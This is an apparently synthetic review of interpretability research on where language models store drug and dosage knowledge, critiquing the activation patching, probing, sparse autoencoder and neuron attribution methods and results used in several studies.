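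Activation patching is more selective than lesioning because it leaves the layer in place and changes only what differs between two prompts. In one pair that Marinescu and colleagues used, the clean prompt describes a patient with "chest pain and shortness of breath", and the expected diagnosis is angina. The corrupted prompt changes the symptoms to "chest pain and coughing", which changes the expected diagnosis to pneumonia.

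The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. In a third run, again on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward part with the saved output from the clean run. If the answer moves towards angina, that output carried information about the difference between the two patients.

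The score is a normalised logit difference:

$$P = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit for "Angina" minus the logit for "Pneumonia". Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. Then

$$P = \frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{3.0}{5.0} = 0.6$$

The patch has restored 60 per cent of the difference. A score of 0 means that it changed nothing, and 1 means full restoration.

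A layer can score high without storing the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation saved from a late layer comes from a run in which all the earlier layers were clean too, so it may only carry an answer that those layers had already computed. Early layers can mislead for a different reason. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. It attributes them to the first feed-forward block, which strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

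### When the denominator is nearly zero

The formula breaks down if the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts. Suppose the logit difference is 0.3 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run:

$$P = \frac{1.5 - 0.1}{0.3 - 0.1} = \frac{1.4}{0.2} = 7.0$$

The patch moved the logit difference by 1.4, less than half as much as in the first example, but the score is more than ten times as high. The model prefers "Angina" for both patients here, so there was almost nothing to restore. If the clean and corrupted values were swapped, the same patched value would score −6.0.

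One such pair can dominate an average. With nine pairs at 0.6 and one at 7.0, the mean is 1.24, which looks like more than full restoration. Dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators gives 28.4/45.2, or 0.63.

Some of the published dosage scores seem to have this problem. Marinescu and colleagues report an effect of 7.33 ± 12.29 at the best layer of Qwen-32B. They also tested six medical and life-science models. Among these, the best layer of ClinicalCamel-70B scored 21.25 ± 46.75, and PMC-LLaMA-13B averaged −3.43 across its layers. Small denominators in a few pairs are the most likely explanation for such large and variable scores, but confirming this would require the raw logit differences.

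A score above 1 is not always an error. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read bar charts, treats it as overshooting, where the patch shifts the answer further than the clean prompt did. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) links overshooting to redundancy, where several components each carry enough information to change the answer. This could more easily explain a steady score of about 2 than one of 21.25 ± 46.75.

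The simplest precaution is to choose pairs that the model clearly distinguishes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of number comparison, the denominator averaged 10 to 13 logits, so a shift of 1.4 logits would typically change the score by less than 0.15. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the division by taking the cases that the clean model ranks correctly and counting how often the patched model still ranks them correctly.

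Marinescu and colleagues also report how many patches scored above 0.5. This measure limits the influence of a single very large score, but a 7.0 from a pair that the model cannot distinguish still counts as a success.

### Choosing the prompts and the score

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments changed either which letter was correct or the content of the correct option, and these two changes trace different things. The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what is traced for a question such as "What is the usual starting dose of amlodipine for an adult?"

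| Change to the question | New answer | What patching would trace |
|---|---|---|
| "amlodipine" becomes "lisinopril", another blood-pressure drug | 10 mg | Which drug it is |
| "starting" becomes "maximum" | 10 mg | Which of the drug's doses |
| "an adult" becomes "a frail elderly adult" | 2.5 mg, as an option | What kind of patient |

The answer to every version of the prompt is a dose in milligrams, so none of these pairs would reveal which components detect that a question is about doses. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for exploring a model and a wider range of prompts for confirming a result.

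Some earlier studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words, using 145 pairs of general facts. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely visible with swapped words. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and they prefer swaps in which the old and new words have the same number of tokens. "Lisinopril" would therefore be a good replacement for "amlodipine" only in a model that splits both into the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of Llama3.3-70B.

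The direction of the patch also affects which components a researcher finds. Marinescu and colleagues copied clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose the model needs one component to identify amlodipine and another to register "starting", and the corrupted prompt changes both words. Restoring either component alone would not recover the answer, but disrupting either one would ruin it, so only the second test would find them. If two components each supply the dose independently, only the first test would find them, because the model can still answer when one is disrupted.

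Both guides recommend the logit difference as the main score, because probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others, as they did in the ranking of single neurons. The choice of score can also change where a fact appears to be located. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward blocks using swapped words, the effects at the last token of the subject's name were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

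The logit difference can also mislead, because damage to the model can look like recovery. In the first worked example, the corrupted run strongly favours "Pneumonia", with a difference of −2.0. A patch that wrecked the model's predictions and left both answers equally likely would bring the difference to 0 and score 2.0/5.0 = 0.4. To detect this, a researcher has to check whether the right answer became more likely or the wrong one only became less likely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore reports the log-probability of each answer alongside the logit difference, and counts an effect as significant only if its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.

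*Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses the difference in probability for tasks where raw logits could mislead. This measure has the advantage of always lying between −1 and 1. For a dose such as 2.5 mg, the method in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* would be more suitable because it sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a number instead of scoring only the first.

### Drawing the map

Marinescu and colleagues smooth each profile across neighbouring layers before marking layers on the map. For clustering, they mark the three-layer window where the silhouette score rises most steeply. For saliency, lesioning and patching, they mark up to three intervals per measure, each made up of at least two adjacent layers with values above the 75th percentile.

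The steepest rise may not be where the groups are most distinct. In Llama3.3-70B, symptoms cluster best at layer 63, but the researchers conclude from the whole map that the model learns symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40. Looking for the point where groups begin to form is reasonable, but the rule marks a window even when no groups ever form. Gemma3-27B's symptom scores are negative at every layer, so its steepest rise is only from one negative value to another.

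The percentile rule has a similar fault. In an 80-layer model, about 20 layers lie above the 75th percentile whatever the profile looks like. If every lesioning score were between 2.0 and 2.2, the rule would still mark the layers nearest 2.2. Requiring two adjacent layers does little to prevent this, because smoothing turns random fluctuations into runs of high values.

Marinescu and colleagues argue that agreement between methods with different assumptions makes a result more credible. But some agreement would occur by chance. If the three percentile measures each marked 20 of the 80 layers at random, about 46 layers would be marked at least once and 12 or 13 at least twice. The measures can also agree for a reason unrelated to medicine, since any layer that the model needs for all its answers could score highly on saliency, lesioning and patching.

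A map of medical knowledge therefore needs a comparison with something non-medical. One could run the same procedure on questions about capital cities, with the same wording and answers of similar length, and subtract that profile from the medical one to remove layers that matter equally for both. Marinescu and colleagues report no such control. They compare five kinds of medical knowledge, which is a partial substitute, but the prompts for each are worded differently. The lesioning prompt for age asks how long people live around the world, which is hardly a medical question, while the one for diseases describes a 30-year-old woman with a chronic cough. Differences between rows of the map could come from the form of the question as well as its subject.

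*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) uses stricter checks to address the concern that layers may seem to specialise only because of which tokens the researcher chose to score. The checks include shuffling the text of worked solutions while keeping the same tokens, and making the disturbance equally large in every domain. A knowledge map of drugs could use both of these checks.

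### Adding up neuron scores

The other way to find a region is to start from individual neurons. Chen and colleagues summed each neuron's QRNCA scores over all the questions in a subject and plotted the totals on a grid, with one row for each layer of Llama-2-7B and one column for each neuron in a layer. A cell is bright if its neuron scored highly on one question or moderately on many.

For the school subjects (biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography), most of each grid was dark, but regions were visible in layers 10 to 15. In the language grids, the bright cells were more scattered and the regions smaller, especially for Arabic and Russian. However, the subjects shared more neurons with one another than the languages did, so a visible region for biology is not exclusive to biology.

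Counting the neurons by layer gives a slightly different result, with most in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30. Chen and colleagues suggest that the middle layers build up knowledge of a subject and the top layers mainly prepare the next token. The common neurons that QRNCA discards were concentrated near the top, which fits this account.

Only the vertical position on such a grid is meaningful. The neurons in a feed-forward block have no natural order, and rearranging them along with their weights would not change the model's output. Bright neurons that sit side by side are therefore no more of a unit than if they were scattered across the row. The grid can show that a subject draws on certain layers or on a small number of neurons, but neighbouring columns are not equivalent to neighbouring tissue in a brain.

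The regions may also reflect vocabulary. Biology questions and their answer options share words such as "cell" and "electron transport", so a neuron that responds to biological language could score on many questions without contributing any particular fact. Adding paired questions that use the same vocabulary but ask for different facts could test for this.

None of the six subjects is clinical. Biology is the closest, and its 100 questions come from a high-school exam, so the grids do not show whether drug doses would form a region in Llama-2-7B or whether such a region would overlap with the one for biology.

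## Where do experiments place drug and dosage knowledge?

Few studies have looked for drug knowledge inside language models, and their results disagree. One study placed it in the first ten layers. Another placed it in the middle of one model and the second half of two others. A third found it equally readable at all three depths tested. The studies also tested different kinds of knowledge, such as a drug's class, the disease it treats or its side effects. Only Marinescu and colleagues tested doses, and only one of their four dosage prompts requires the model to state a dose.

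### Layers 15 to 45, in one model

The clearest published answer is the knowledge map of Llama3.3-70B, whose 80 layers are numbered 0 to 79.

| Kind of knowledge | Layers on the map |
|---|---|
| Patient's age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, or possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug doses | 0–40, described as more inconclusive |

The range for drugs covers 31 of the 80 layers, so even if it is right, it rules out less than two thirds of them. It also applies only to Llama. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most analyses point to the second half of the layers. Marinescu and colleagues advise engineers who want to retrain a model on medical tasks, or remove a bias from it, to concentrate on the layers they identified, but engineers who applied the Llama result to Qwen would probably retrain the wrong half.

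The four measures behind the drug range used different tasks. For clustering, the model only had to read a sentence containing a drug's name. The saliency prompt describes a patient with high cholesterol and diseased arteries, and the expected answer is "Atorvastatin". The patching prompts also go from a condition to a drug, such as from depression to sertraline. The lesioning prompt goes from a drug, metformin, to its side effects. A model could recognise a name, choose a treatment and recall side effects in three different places, and the map would still combine them into one range.

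The clustering scores are weak. Llama3.3-70B groups drugs by medical specialty with a silhouette score of 0.19 ± 0.13 at its best layer, and by mechanism of action with 0.07 ± 0.08. The ranges overlap, and each score is the highest across 80 layers, so some of its size is probably luck. Averaged over all layers, the scores are 0.05 and −0.01. The groups are most distinct at layers 78 and 75, about 30 layers after the region that supposedly holds drug knowledge (layers 15 to 45). This does not strictly contradict the map, which marks where the groups start to form.

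The preference for specialty is more convincing across models, because specialty had the higher best score in ten of the eleven models tested and tied in GPT-OSS-120B. The highest score was 0.26 ± 0.11, in the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, but MedGemma-27B, also a medical model, scored only 0.01. The eleven results are not independent, since they presumably use the same drugs and labels, and some of the models are closely related.

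A model can separate drugs by mechanism and still get a low silhouette score for mechanism, because the score compares a drug's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Calcium channel blockers and beta blockers, for example, are both heart drugs. Suppose amlodipine lies an average of 2 units from the other calcium channel blockers, 2.5 from the beta blockers and 6 from the nearest drugs outside cardiology. Its mechanism score is (2.5 − 2)/2.5 = 0.2. If its average distance to all other heart drugs is 2.3, its specialty score is (6 − 2.3)/6 = 0.62. The specialty score is about three times as high because both mechanisms belong to the same specialty.

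In Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B, activations at some intermediate layers, including layer 20 in Gemma, collapse into a few clumps on the UMAP plots and separate again by the final layers. Removing a layer damaged these two models' answers more than it damaged the other models' answers. Marinescu and colleagues do not know whether the collapse comes from the models' design, their training or their data.

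Some results on other medical concepts could matter for doses. Llama3.3-70B has a gap at layer 37 between its representations of patients aged 17 and 18. The amlodipine label's dose range for children also ends at 17, so it would be useful to know whether this gap affects the doses the model gives. Layer 37 is well outside the layers that the map marks for age, so the map can leave out a lot. The model's representation of disease also curves back on itself. For Parkinson's disease and COPD, a lung disease, descriptions of some late stages lie closer to the healthy stage than those of earlier stages do. This result comes from only four diseases, with nine stages each.

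### The first ten layers, for drug classes

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2026) place knowledge of drug classes in much earlier layers. They studied two 32-layer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the biomedical OpenBioLLM-8B. They used lists kept by the US National Library of Medicine to build questions that name a drug class and offer two compounds as answers. Llama answered 90 per cent correctly and OpenBioLLM 92 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

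One question asks whether ergotamine or araldite is a vasoconstrictor (a substance that narrows blood vessels). The corrupted version asks which is a bronchoconstrictor (a substance that narrows the airways), and the expected answer changes to araldite. Araldite is better known as a brand of epoxy glue. The researchers drew the wrong options at random, so a model could answer some questions just by identifying which option is a medicine.

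Khwaja and colleagues first patched the residual stream, one token at a time. Copying in the clean activations at the class name in the first ten layers moved the answer back towards the original. They then patched the feed-forward blocks. Restoring a single block had little effect, so they restored up to ten neighbouring blocks together. The largest effects averaged 0.76 at the class name, compared with 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. Within the class name, the middle tokens mattered much more than the last one. Earlier work on general facts had found the strongest effects at the last token of the subject, and Khwaja and colleagues suggest that models may form drug classes by a different mechanism.

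They conclude that early layers play a key role in storing knowledge of drug classes. The experiment's design gives several reasons to doubt this, though nobody has tested them on these models.

The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the class name. At the start of layer 0, each vector represents only its own token, so replacing the vectors of all the changed tokens recreates the clean prompt and scores 1. The same would happen with any question. If one prompt asked for a city in France and the other for a city in Japan, patching "France" early would restore the answer, though the patch contains no knowledge about Paris. Patching one of several changed tokens, or patching a few layers later, also restores part of the question. Patching feed-forward blocks is less direct because the corrupted token's own vector stays in the stream, but the clean output of ten blocks could largely outweigh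 it. A large early effect at the changed words therefore mainly shows that the answer depends on those words.

The order of the prompt also limits what the experiment can show. These models process text from left to right, so the vectors at the class name contain nothing about the text that follows. In the example, "ergotamine" comes after "vasoconstrictor agents", so the patch cannot carry a judgement that ergotamine belongs to the class. It could carry general knowledge about vasoconstrictors, perhaps including typical members, which later layers compare with the options. It could also carry only the identity of the class, with the knowledge added later. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

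The result about middle tokens may also have a simple cause. In the example, both class names end in "agents". That token starts with the same vector in both runs, so patching it in the earliest layers can change very little. Repeating the test with one-word names that differ at the end would show whether drug classes behave differently from other facts. It would also help to keep the class fixed, change the drugs, and look for the layers where the model connects a drug with its class.

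Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish opposite drug classes, using 300 prompts per class. The pairs were adrenergic alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists, which stimulate or block the same receptors, and stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system. Probes trained on single tokens before the first layer scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Probes trained on the sum of all the tokens in the class name scored 1.00 for both pairs in both models. The researchers infer that the meaning of a drug class is spread across tokens and is already present before the first layer.

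A simpler explanation is that the probe distinguishes the drug classes by their names. Llama models add no information about position before the first layer, so the summed vector for "adrenergic alpha-agonists" should be identical in every prompt that spells it the same way. The probe then only has to separate two fixed vectors, both of which appear in its training data. It would do as well with non-medical names such as "apple pie" and "apple juice". Probing single tokens works badly because the two names share most of their tokens, and "adrenergic" alone does not identify the class. A test of pharmacological knowledge would need held-out drugs, for example training the probe on amphetamine and diazepam and testing it on other stimulants and depressants.

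### Side effects at three depths

Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, did use drugs left out of training. They probed Gemma-2-9b-it, a general Google model with 42 layers, for knowledge of four serious harms. Their data came from a published reference set of 399 drug-harm pairs. Evidence supports a causal link for 165 of the pairs, but not for the other 234.

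The researchers ran the drug names through the model and passed the activations to sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained on the same model. The autoencoders turn each token's vector of 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features, most of them zero. For each drug, they took every feature's highest value across the tokens of the name. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the drug causes the harm, with a penalty that made it rely on few features.

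The AUCs at layer 9 were high. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful pair above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Harm | AUC at layer 9 | Compared with asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.957 | Classifier better |
| Acute liver injury | 0.902 | No significant difference |
| Heart attack | 0.954 | Classifier better |
| Bleeding in the stomach or gut | 0.963 | Classifier better |

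Berkowitz and colleagues also asked the model directly, having it answer yes or no and using the probabilities of those words. The comparison favours the classifier because it had learned from labelled examples while the model had none and, by the researchers' own account, they did little to optimise the question. Even so, the classifier's scores are good evidence that activations at a drug's name contain information about its harms.

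The evidence about where the knowledge is located is less clear. Features from layers 9, 20 and 31 performed almost equally well, as one would expect in a residual stream, where information added by an early layer can remain readable in all the later ones. The layer where the information first appears is a more useful guide to location. Small neural networks trained on the ordinary activations improved substantially over layers 0 to 9 and then levelled off. A classifier that only recognised words, as the drug-class probes may have done, might be expected to score highly from the start. The improvement therefore gives some support to an early role for drug knowledge, at least in this model, although part of it could come from the model joining fragments of a name into one representation.

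Related drugs may also have made the test easier. Ibuprofen and ketoprofen are both anti-inflammatory drugs that can cause bleeding, and both names end in "-profen". If one is in the training data and the other in the test set, the classifier could label the second correctly by recognising its drug class or even the ending of its name. Excluding whole drug classes from the training data and testing on them would be stricter.

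The individual features were hard to interpret. When Berkowitz and colleagues checked them by hand, only 46.6 per cent were even somewhat related to science. One feature in the kidney model responds to mentions of footwear or ankles, and they speculate that it reflects conditions that affect mobility or circulation. It is at least as plausible that the classifier picked the feature by chance, since it had about 100 drugs per harm and 131,072 features to choose from.

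### Other medical uses of sparse autoencoders

Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that sparse autoencoders could help check clinical models. If a model recommended an unsafe drug, for example, the active features might show whether it had ignored an allergy mentioned in the prompt. They report no experiments, and they describe the autoencoders as tools for auditing a model afterwards, which cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

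Cost is one obstacle. Each layer needs its own autoencoder, and Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one typically takes 500 to 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and costs $1,000 to $4,000. The $4,000 figure looks too low, because 3,000 hours at their own price of $2 to $4 an hour would cost $6,000 to $12,000. Even at $1,000 each, covering all 80 layers of Llama3.3-70B would cost $80,000. People also have to name the features, and doctors may disagree. One doctor might label a feature that is active for "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" as a heart attack, while another might label it as unstable angina.

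Most of the other medical studies apply sparse autoencoders to topics other than drug facts. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, apply them to medical images, where 10 features recover up to 87.8 per cent of the original performance. *Glyph* (2026) combines features from images, reports and laboratory results, and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to explain why a search system ranks one medical document above another. Two studies examine how wording affects MedGemma. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines layer 17 of the 4-billion-parameter version to explain why paraphrasing a question can change the answer. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, study how wrong hints mislead the 27-billion-parameter version, and find that this susceptibility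 is highly distributed.

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists a feature in an early layer of GPT-2 small labelled "mentions of medication dosage". Another language model wrote the label based on text that activates the feature. The label suggests that the feature detects mentions of doses in general. Such a feature could be active on both "5 mg of amlodipine" and "500 mg of amlodipine", so its activity would not show that the model knows which dose is right.

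### What the dosage experiment asked

The dosage experiment of Marinescu and colleagues uses amlodipine as its example, but most of its prompts already contain the dose.

| Measure | What the prompt does | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | States that a patient took 5 mg of amlodipine | Nothing |
| Saliency | States the dose and asks if the patient will be alive or dead | "alive" or "dead" |
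| Lesioning | Asks for a safe dose and a lethal dose | Both doses |
| Patching | States a dose of 5 mg or 100 mg and asks for the patient's condition | "stable" or "dead" |

The saliency and patching prompts test whether the model can predict that an overdose will kill, but a prescriber needs to know the usual starting dose and the maximum. A model could encode 20 mg as the usual dose and still give the expected answers, because 5 mg would still count as safe and 100 mg as dangerous. It could also give them by associating large numbers with death, without encoding anything about amlodipine. The expected answer that 100 mg will kill is itself questionable. That dose is ten times the daily maximum and can be fatal, but some patients survive it.

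A better pair of prompts would keep the number and change the drug. For example, 100 mg is an ordinary daily dose of the antidepressant sertraline but a dangerous overdose of amlodipine. Patching between these two prompts would at least trace something specific to the drug, but it would not show where the model gets the 5 in "5 mg once daily", because neither prompt requires the model to produce that number.

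Only the lesioning prompt requires the model to recall doses. However, an otherwise perfect answer that changed the safe dose from 5 mg to 50 mg might be scored as only slightly degraded.

### The dosage results

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of doses is probably in layers 0 to 40 of Llama3.3-70B, though they call these results more inconclusive than the others. They say that saliency and patching both point to the first half of the model but disagree about the exact layers. This agreement is weak, since two measures would point to the same half by chance half the time.

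Their tables make even the broad conclusion doubtful. The scores below are normalised patching effects, which normally lie between 0 and 1.

| Model | Best layer | Effect there | Mean over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 79 | 2.64 ± 1.36 | 2.20 ± 1.17 |
| Gemma3-27B | 8 | 0.92 ± 0.61 | 0.79 ± 0.70 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0 | 1.71 ± 1.49 | 1.25 ± 0.85 |
| Qwen-32B | 0 | 7.33 ± 12.29 | 5.16 ± 7.84 |
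| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 4.23 ± 11.04 | 2.16 ± 5.77 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79 | 3.22 ± 1.20 | 3.10 ± 1.15 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 0 | 16.00 ± 31.30 | −3.43 ± 12.65 |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | 1 | 21.25 ± 46.75 | 12.06 ± 25.75 |
| Palmyra-Med-70B | 79 | 0.26 ± 0.56 | −0.16 ± 0.67 |
| Meditron-70B | 49 | 1.78 ± 3.32 | 1.69 ± 2.81 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 9 | 1.99 ± 1.03 | 1.70 ± 0.92 |

In Llama3.3-70B, the best layer is the last one, layer 79. Its effect of 2.64 is 0.44 above the mean for all layers, which is much less than the uncertainty of ± 1.36. The profile is nearly flat, so the layers marked on the map may differ from the rest only by noise.

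The average is strange because it implies that patching a typical layer of Llama, on its own, more than doubles the difference it was supposed to restore. If the knowledge were in a few layers, most others should score close to zero. Scores this high almost everywhere again suggest near-zero denominators, meaning the model barely distinguished the two doses in some prompt pairs.

Gemma3-27B is the only model whose best score (0.92) and mean score (0.79) both lie between 0 and 1. Its scores vary little across layers, so they don't identify any particular layer.

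In seven of the eleven models, patching has its largest effect at one of the first two layers or the last. Patching these layers can have large effects regardless of what information the model stores, so these peaks are poor evidence that the model stores doses there.

Copying activations by position may also have put some of them in the wrong place, because some models split numbers into single digits. "100" then becomes three tokens and "5" only one, so the corrupted prompt is two tokens longer and everything after the dose shifts. The newer Qwen3 models split numbers this way. If Qwen-32B does too, this could have added to its erratic scores, unless the researchers corrected for it.

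### Two groups of potassium chloride doses

Marinescu and colleagues also plotted how Llama3.3-70B represents different doses of potassium chloride, a mineral supplement that can stop the heart at high doses. They ran 50 prompts with doses between 1,500 mg, which they give as the recommended dose, and 20,000 mg, which they describe as deadly. They recorded whether the model predicted that the patient would be alive or dead.

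The activations split into two groups in the early layers, as they might if the model separated safe doses from lethal ones, but some doses in the same group led to different predictions. The researchers say they do not understand this mismatch and that it needs further study.

The two clusters may reflect the number of digits in each dose. If the 50 doses were evenly spaced, 23 would have four digits and 27 would have five, so grouping by length would produce clusters of similar size. One would also expect the written form of a number to matter most in early layers. Colouring the plot by number of digits would be an easy way to check this. If this explanation is right, an auditor who took the two groups for "safe" and "lethal" doses would be mistaken, since doses as close as 9,900 and 10,100 would fall into different groups only because of their length.

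### How models represent numbers and units

Research on numbers in general makes this explanation more plausible. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked models to judge how similar pairs of numbers are. The judgements reflected both the distance between the values and the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. By the second measure, 5 and 50 are very close because they differ by one added character, yet giving a patient 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg would be a tenfold overdose. The study did not test doses, so it does not show that models confuse 5 mg with 50 mg, but it gives a reason to test such pairs.

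Models can also represent a number's size well without using it properly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare an ordinary number with one in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the larger number 94.8 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 55.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The gap was larger for Llama-2-7B, where the probe was right 98.4 per cent of the time and the model 50.8 per cent, because the model almost always chose the second number.

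This weakness may seldom affect prescriptions, because doses rarely appear in scientific notation and the models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly. The gap matters more for probing as a method, because a probe could read the correct dose from a medical model's activations while the model's answer to the patient is different.

Such a probe would also have limited precision. In Mistral-7B, Yuchi and colleagues recovered numbers from artificial prompts with a typical error of 2.3 per cent, but the error rose to about 19 per cent in scientific papers. For a 5 mg dose, a 19 per cent error is just under 1 mg, which is small enough to distinguish 5 mg from 10 mg. However, comparisons based on the recovered values became less reliable when the two numbers differed by less than a factor of two. The researchers did not include units, which every dose needs.

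Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, did test units, including milligrams, grams and kilograms. They asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two quantities is larger. The right answer depends on

$$QM = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s(u_1) - \log s(u_2)$$

where $r$ is the number in each quantity and $s(u)$ is the size of its unit. The first quantity is larger if the result is positive. To compare 600 mg with 0.5 g, for example, the numbers contribute 3.08 (using logarithms to base 10) and the units contribute −3, for a total of 0.08. The first quantity is slightly larger.

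The models did well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences when comparing metric lengths. For close comparisons, the exact difference between the quantities explained 2 per cent of the variation in its preferences, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 per cent. The model seems to rely more on weighing these cues against each other than on converting both quantities to the same unit. The other models and units, including units of mass, showed the same general pattern.

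The researchers also changed the parts of the activations that correspond to each cue, and the models' answers shifted in the predicted direction. The effects were strongest at the last token of the second quantity. This is causal evidence for something close to a dose, from a better controlled experiment than the one on amlodipine dosage. However, it shows how models compare two quantities in a prompt, not how they recall one from training.

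These models should detect a confusion between 5 mg and 5 micrograms fairly easily, because the numbers are equal and the units differ by a factor of 1,000. Close doses in different units are more worrying. The strength of levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone) tablets may appear in micrograms or milligrams, so a model might have to compare 125 micrograms with 0.1 mg. The first dose has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, so the two cues conflict, and the doses differ by only 25 per cent. Sasaki and colleagues did not test micrograms, but their results suggest that a model may handle the number and the unit separately. An auditor who found where a model produces the "125" would still have to find what makes it write "micrograms".

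## What does a multiple-choice test show about the neurons found?

Attribution and patching both measure how a change inside a model affects one output, so researchers must choose that output before searching the model for a dose. Chen and colleagues chose the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but a patient who asks a chatbot about amlodipine gets sentences. Whether an auditor can learn anything about those sentences from neurons found through letters depends on how a model picks a letter and how much knowledge it needs to pick the right one.

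### Why researchers score a letter

A free-text answer rarely has a single token to track. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, counts how often responses used generic and brand names. Of the 5,974 responses that named the antidepressant sertraline, 4,555 used only that name, 49 used only the brand name Zoloft, and 1,370 used both. For lisdexamfetamine, a drug for attention deficit disorder, 343 of 1,718 responses used only the brand name, Vyvanse. "Sertraline" and "Zoloft" start with different tokens, so a researcher who tracked the first token of "sertraline" would count the answer as lost whenever the model had only switched names.

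Some questions also have several right answers. Amlodipine and lisinopril are both reasonable first tablets for high blood pressure, so a model that switches from one to the other is still right. A researcher could add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers in all their wordings, but would need a long list that is easy to get wrong. With lettered options, the researcher can include only one acceptable answer and track a single token, its letter, whatever the drug is called.

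In exchange, the model only has to recognise "5 mg once a day" and never has to write it.

### Doubling the neurons and setting them to zero

Chen and colleagues tested the neurons that QRNCA finds in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. They used two sets of questions, neither of them medical. The first has 552 questions from six high-school subjects, with 52 for computer science and 100 for each of the others. The second has 600 questions about general facts such as birthplaces and employers, with 100 in each of six languages.

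For each question they either doubled the neurons' values or set them to zero, and recorded the percentage change in the probability of the correct letter. They then did the same to questions from unrelated fields. The probability change ratio (PCR) compares the two averages:

$$\text{PCR} = \frac{|\text{average change on the related questions}|}{|\text{average change on unrelated questions}|}$$

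A ratio of 1 means that the neurons matter no more to their own question than to any other. These are the results for the school subjects, with changes in per cent:

| Neurons changed | Doubled: own question | Doubled: unrelated | PCR | Zeroed: own question | Zeroed: unrelated | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.03 | 1.0 | +0.06 | +0.11 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge attribution alone | +932 | +922 | 1.0 | −85.7 | −85.3 | 1.0 |
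| QRNCA, common neurons kept | +919 | +328 | 2.8 | −59.3 | −33.6 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA | +77.2 | +17.6 | 4.4 | −27.7 | −5.0 | 5.6 |

The ratio measures how selective the neurons' effects are, not how large. Changing random neurons had almost no effect, so their ratio of 0.55 only compares one tiny change with another. Knowledge attribution alone found neurons with very large effects, but the effects were just as large on unrelated questions. QRNCA's neurons were much more selective, though zeroing them had only about a third of that effect.

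The averages for doubling are hard to interpret because the changes are relative. A probability cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by 932 per cent only if it starts below 0.1. A few questions on which the model gave the right letter a probability near zero could account for most of the average. The averages for zeroing are easier to interpret because no fall can exceed 100 per cent.

On the language questions the ratios were far higher, at 41.2 for doubling and 36.0 for zeroing. (The published averages for doubling, 248.64 and 6.91 per cent, give a ratio of 36.0, so the 41.2 may be an average of separate ratios or a mistake.) One likely reason is that the unrelated questions were in other languages. A neuron that is active only on Russian text would hardly affect a question in French, whether or not it has anything to do with the fact.

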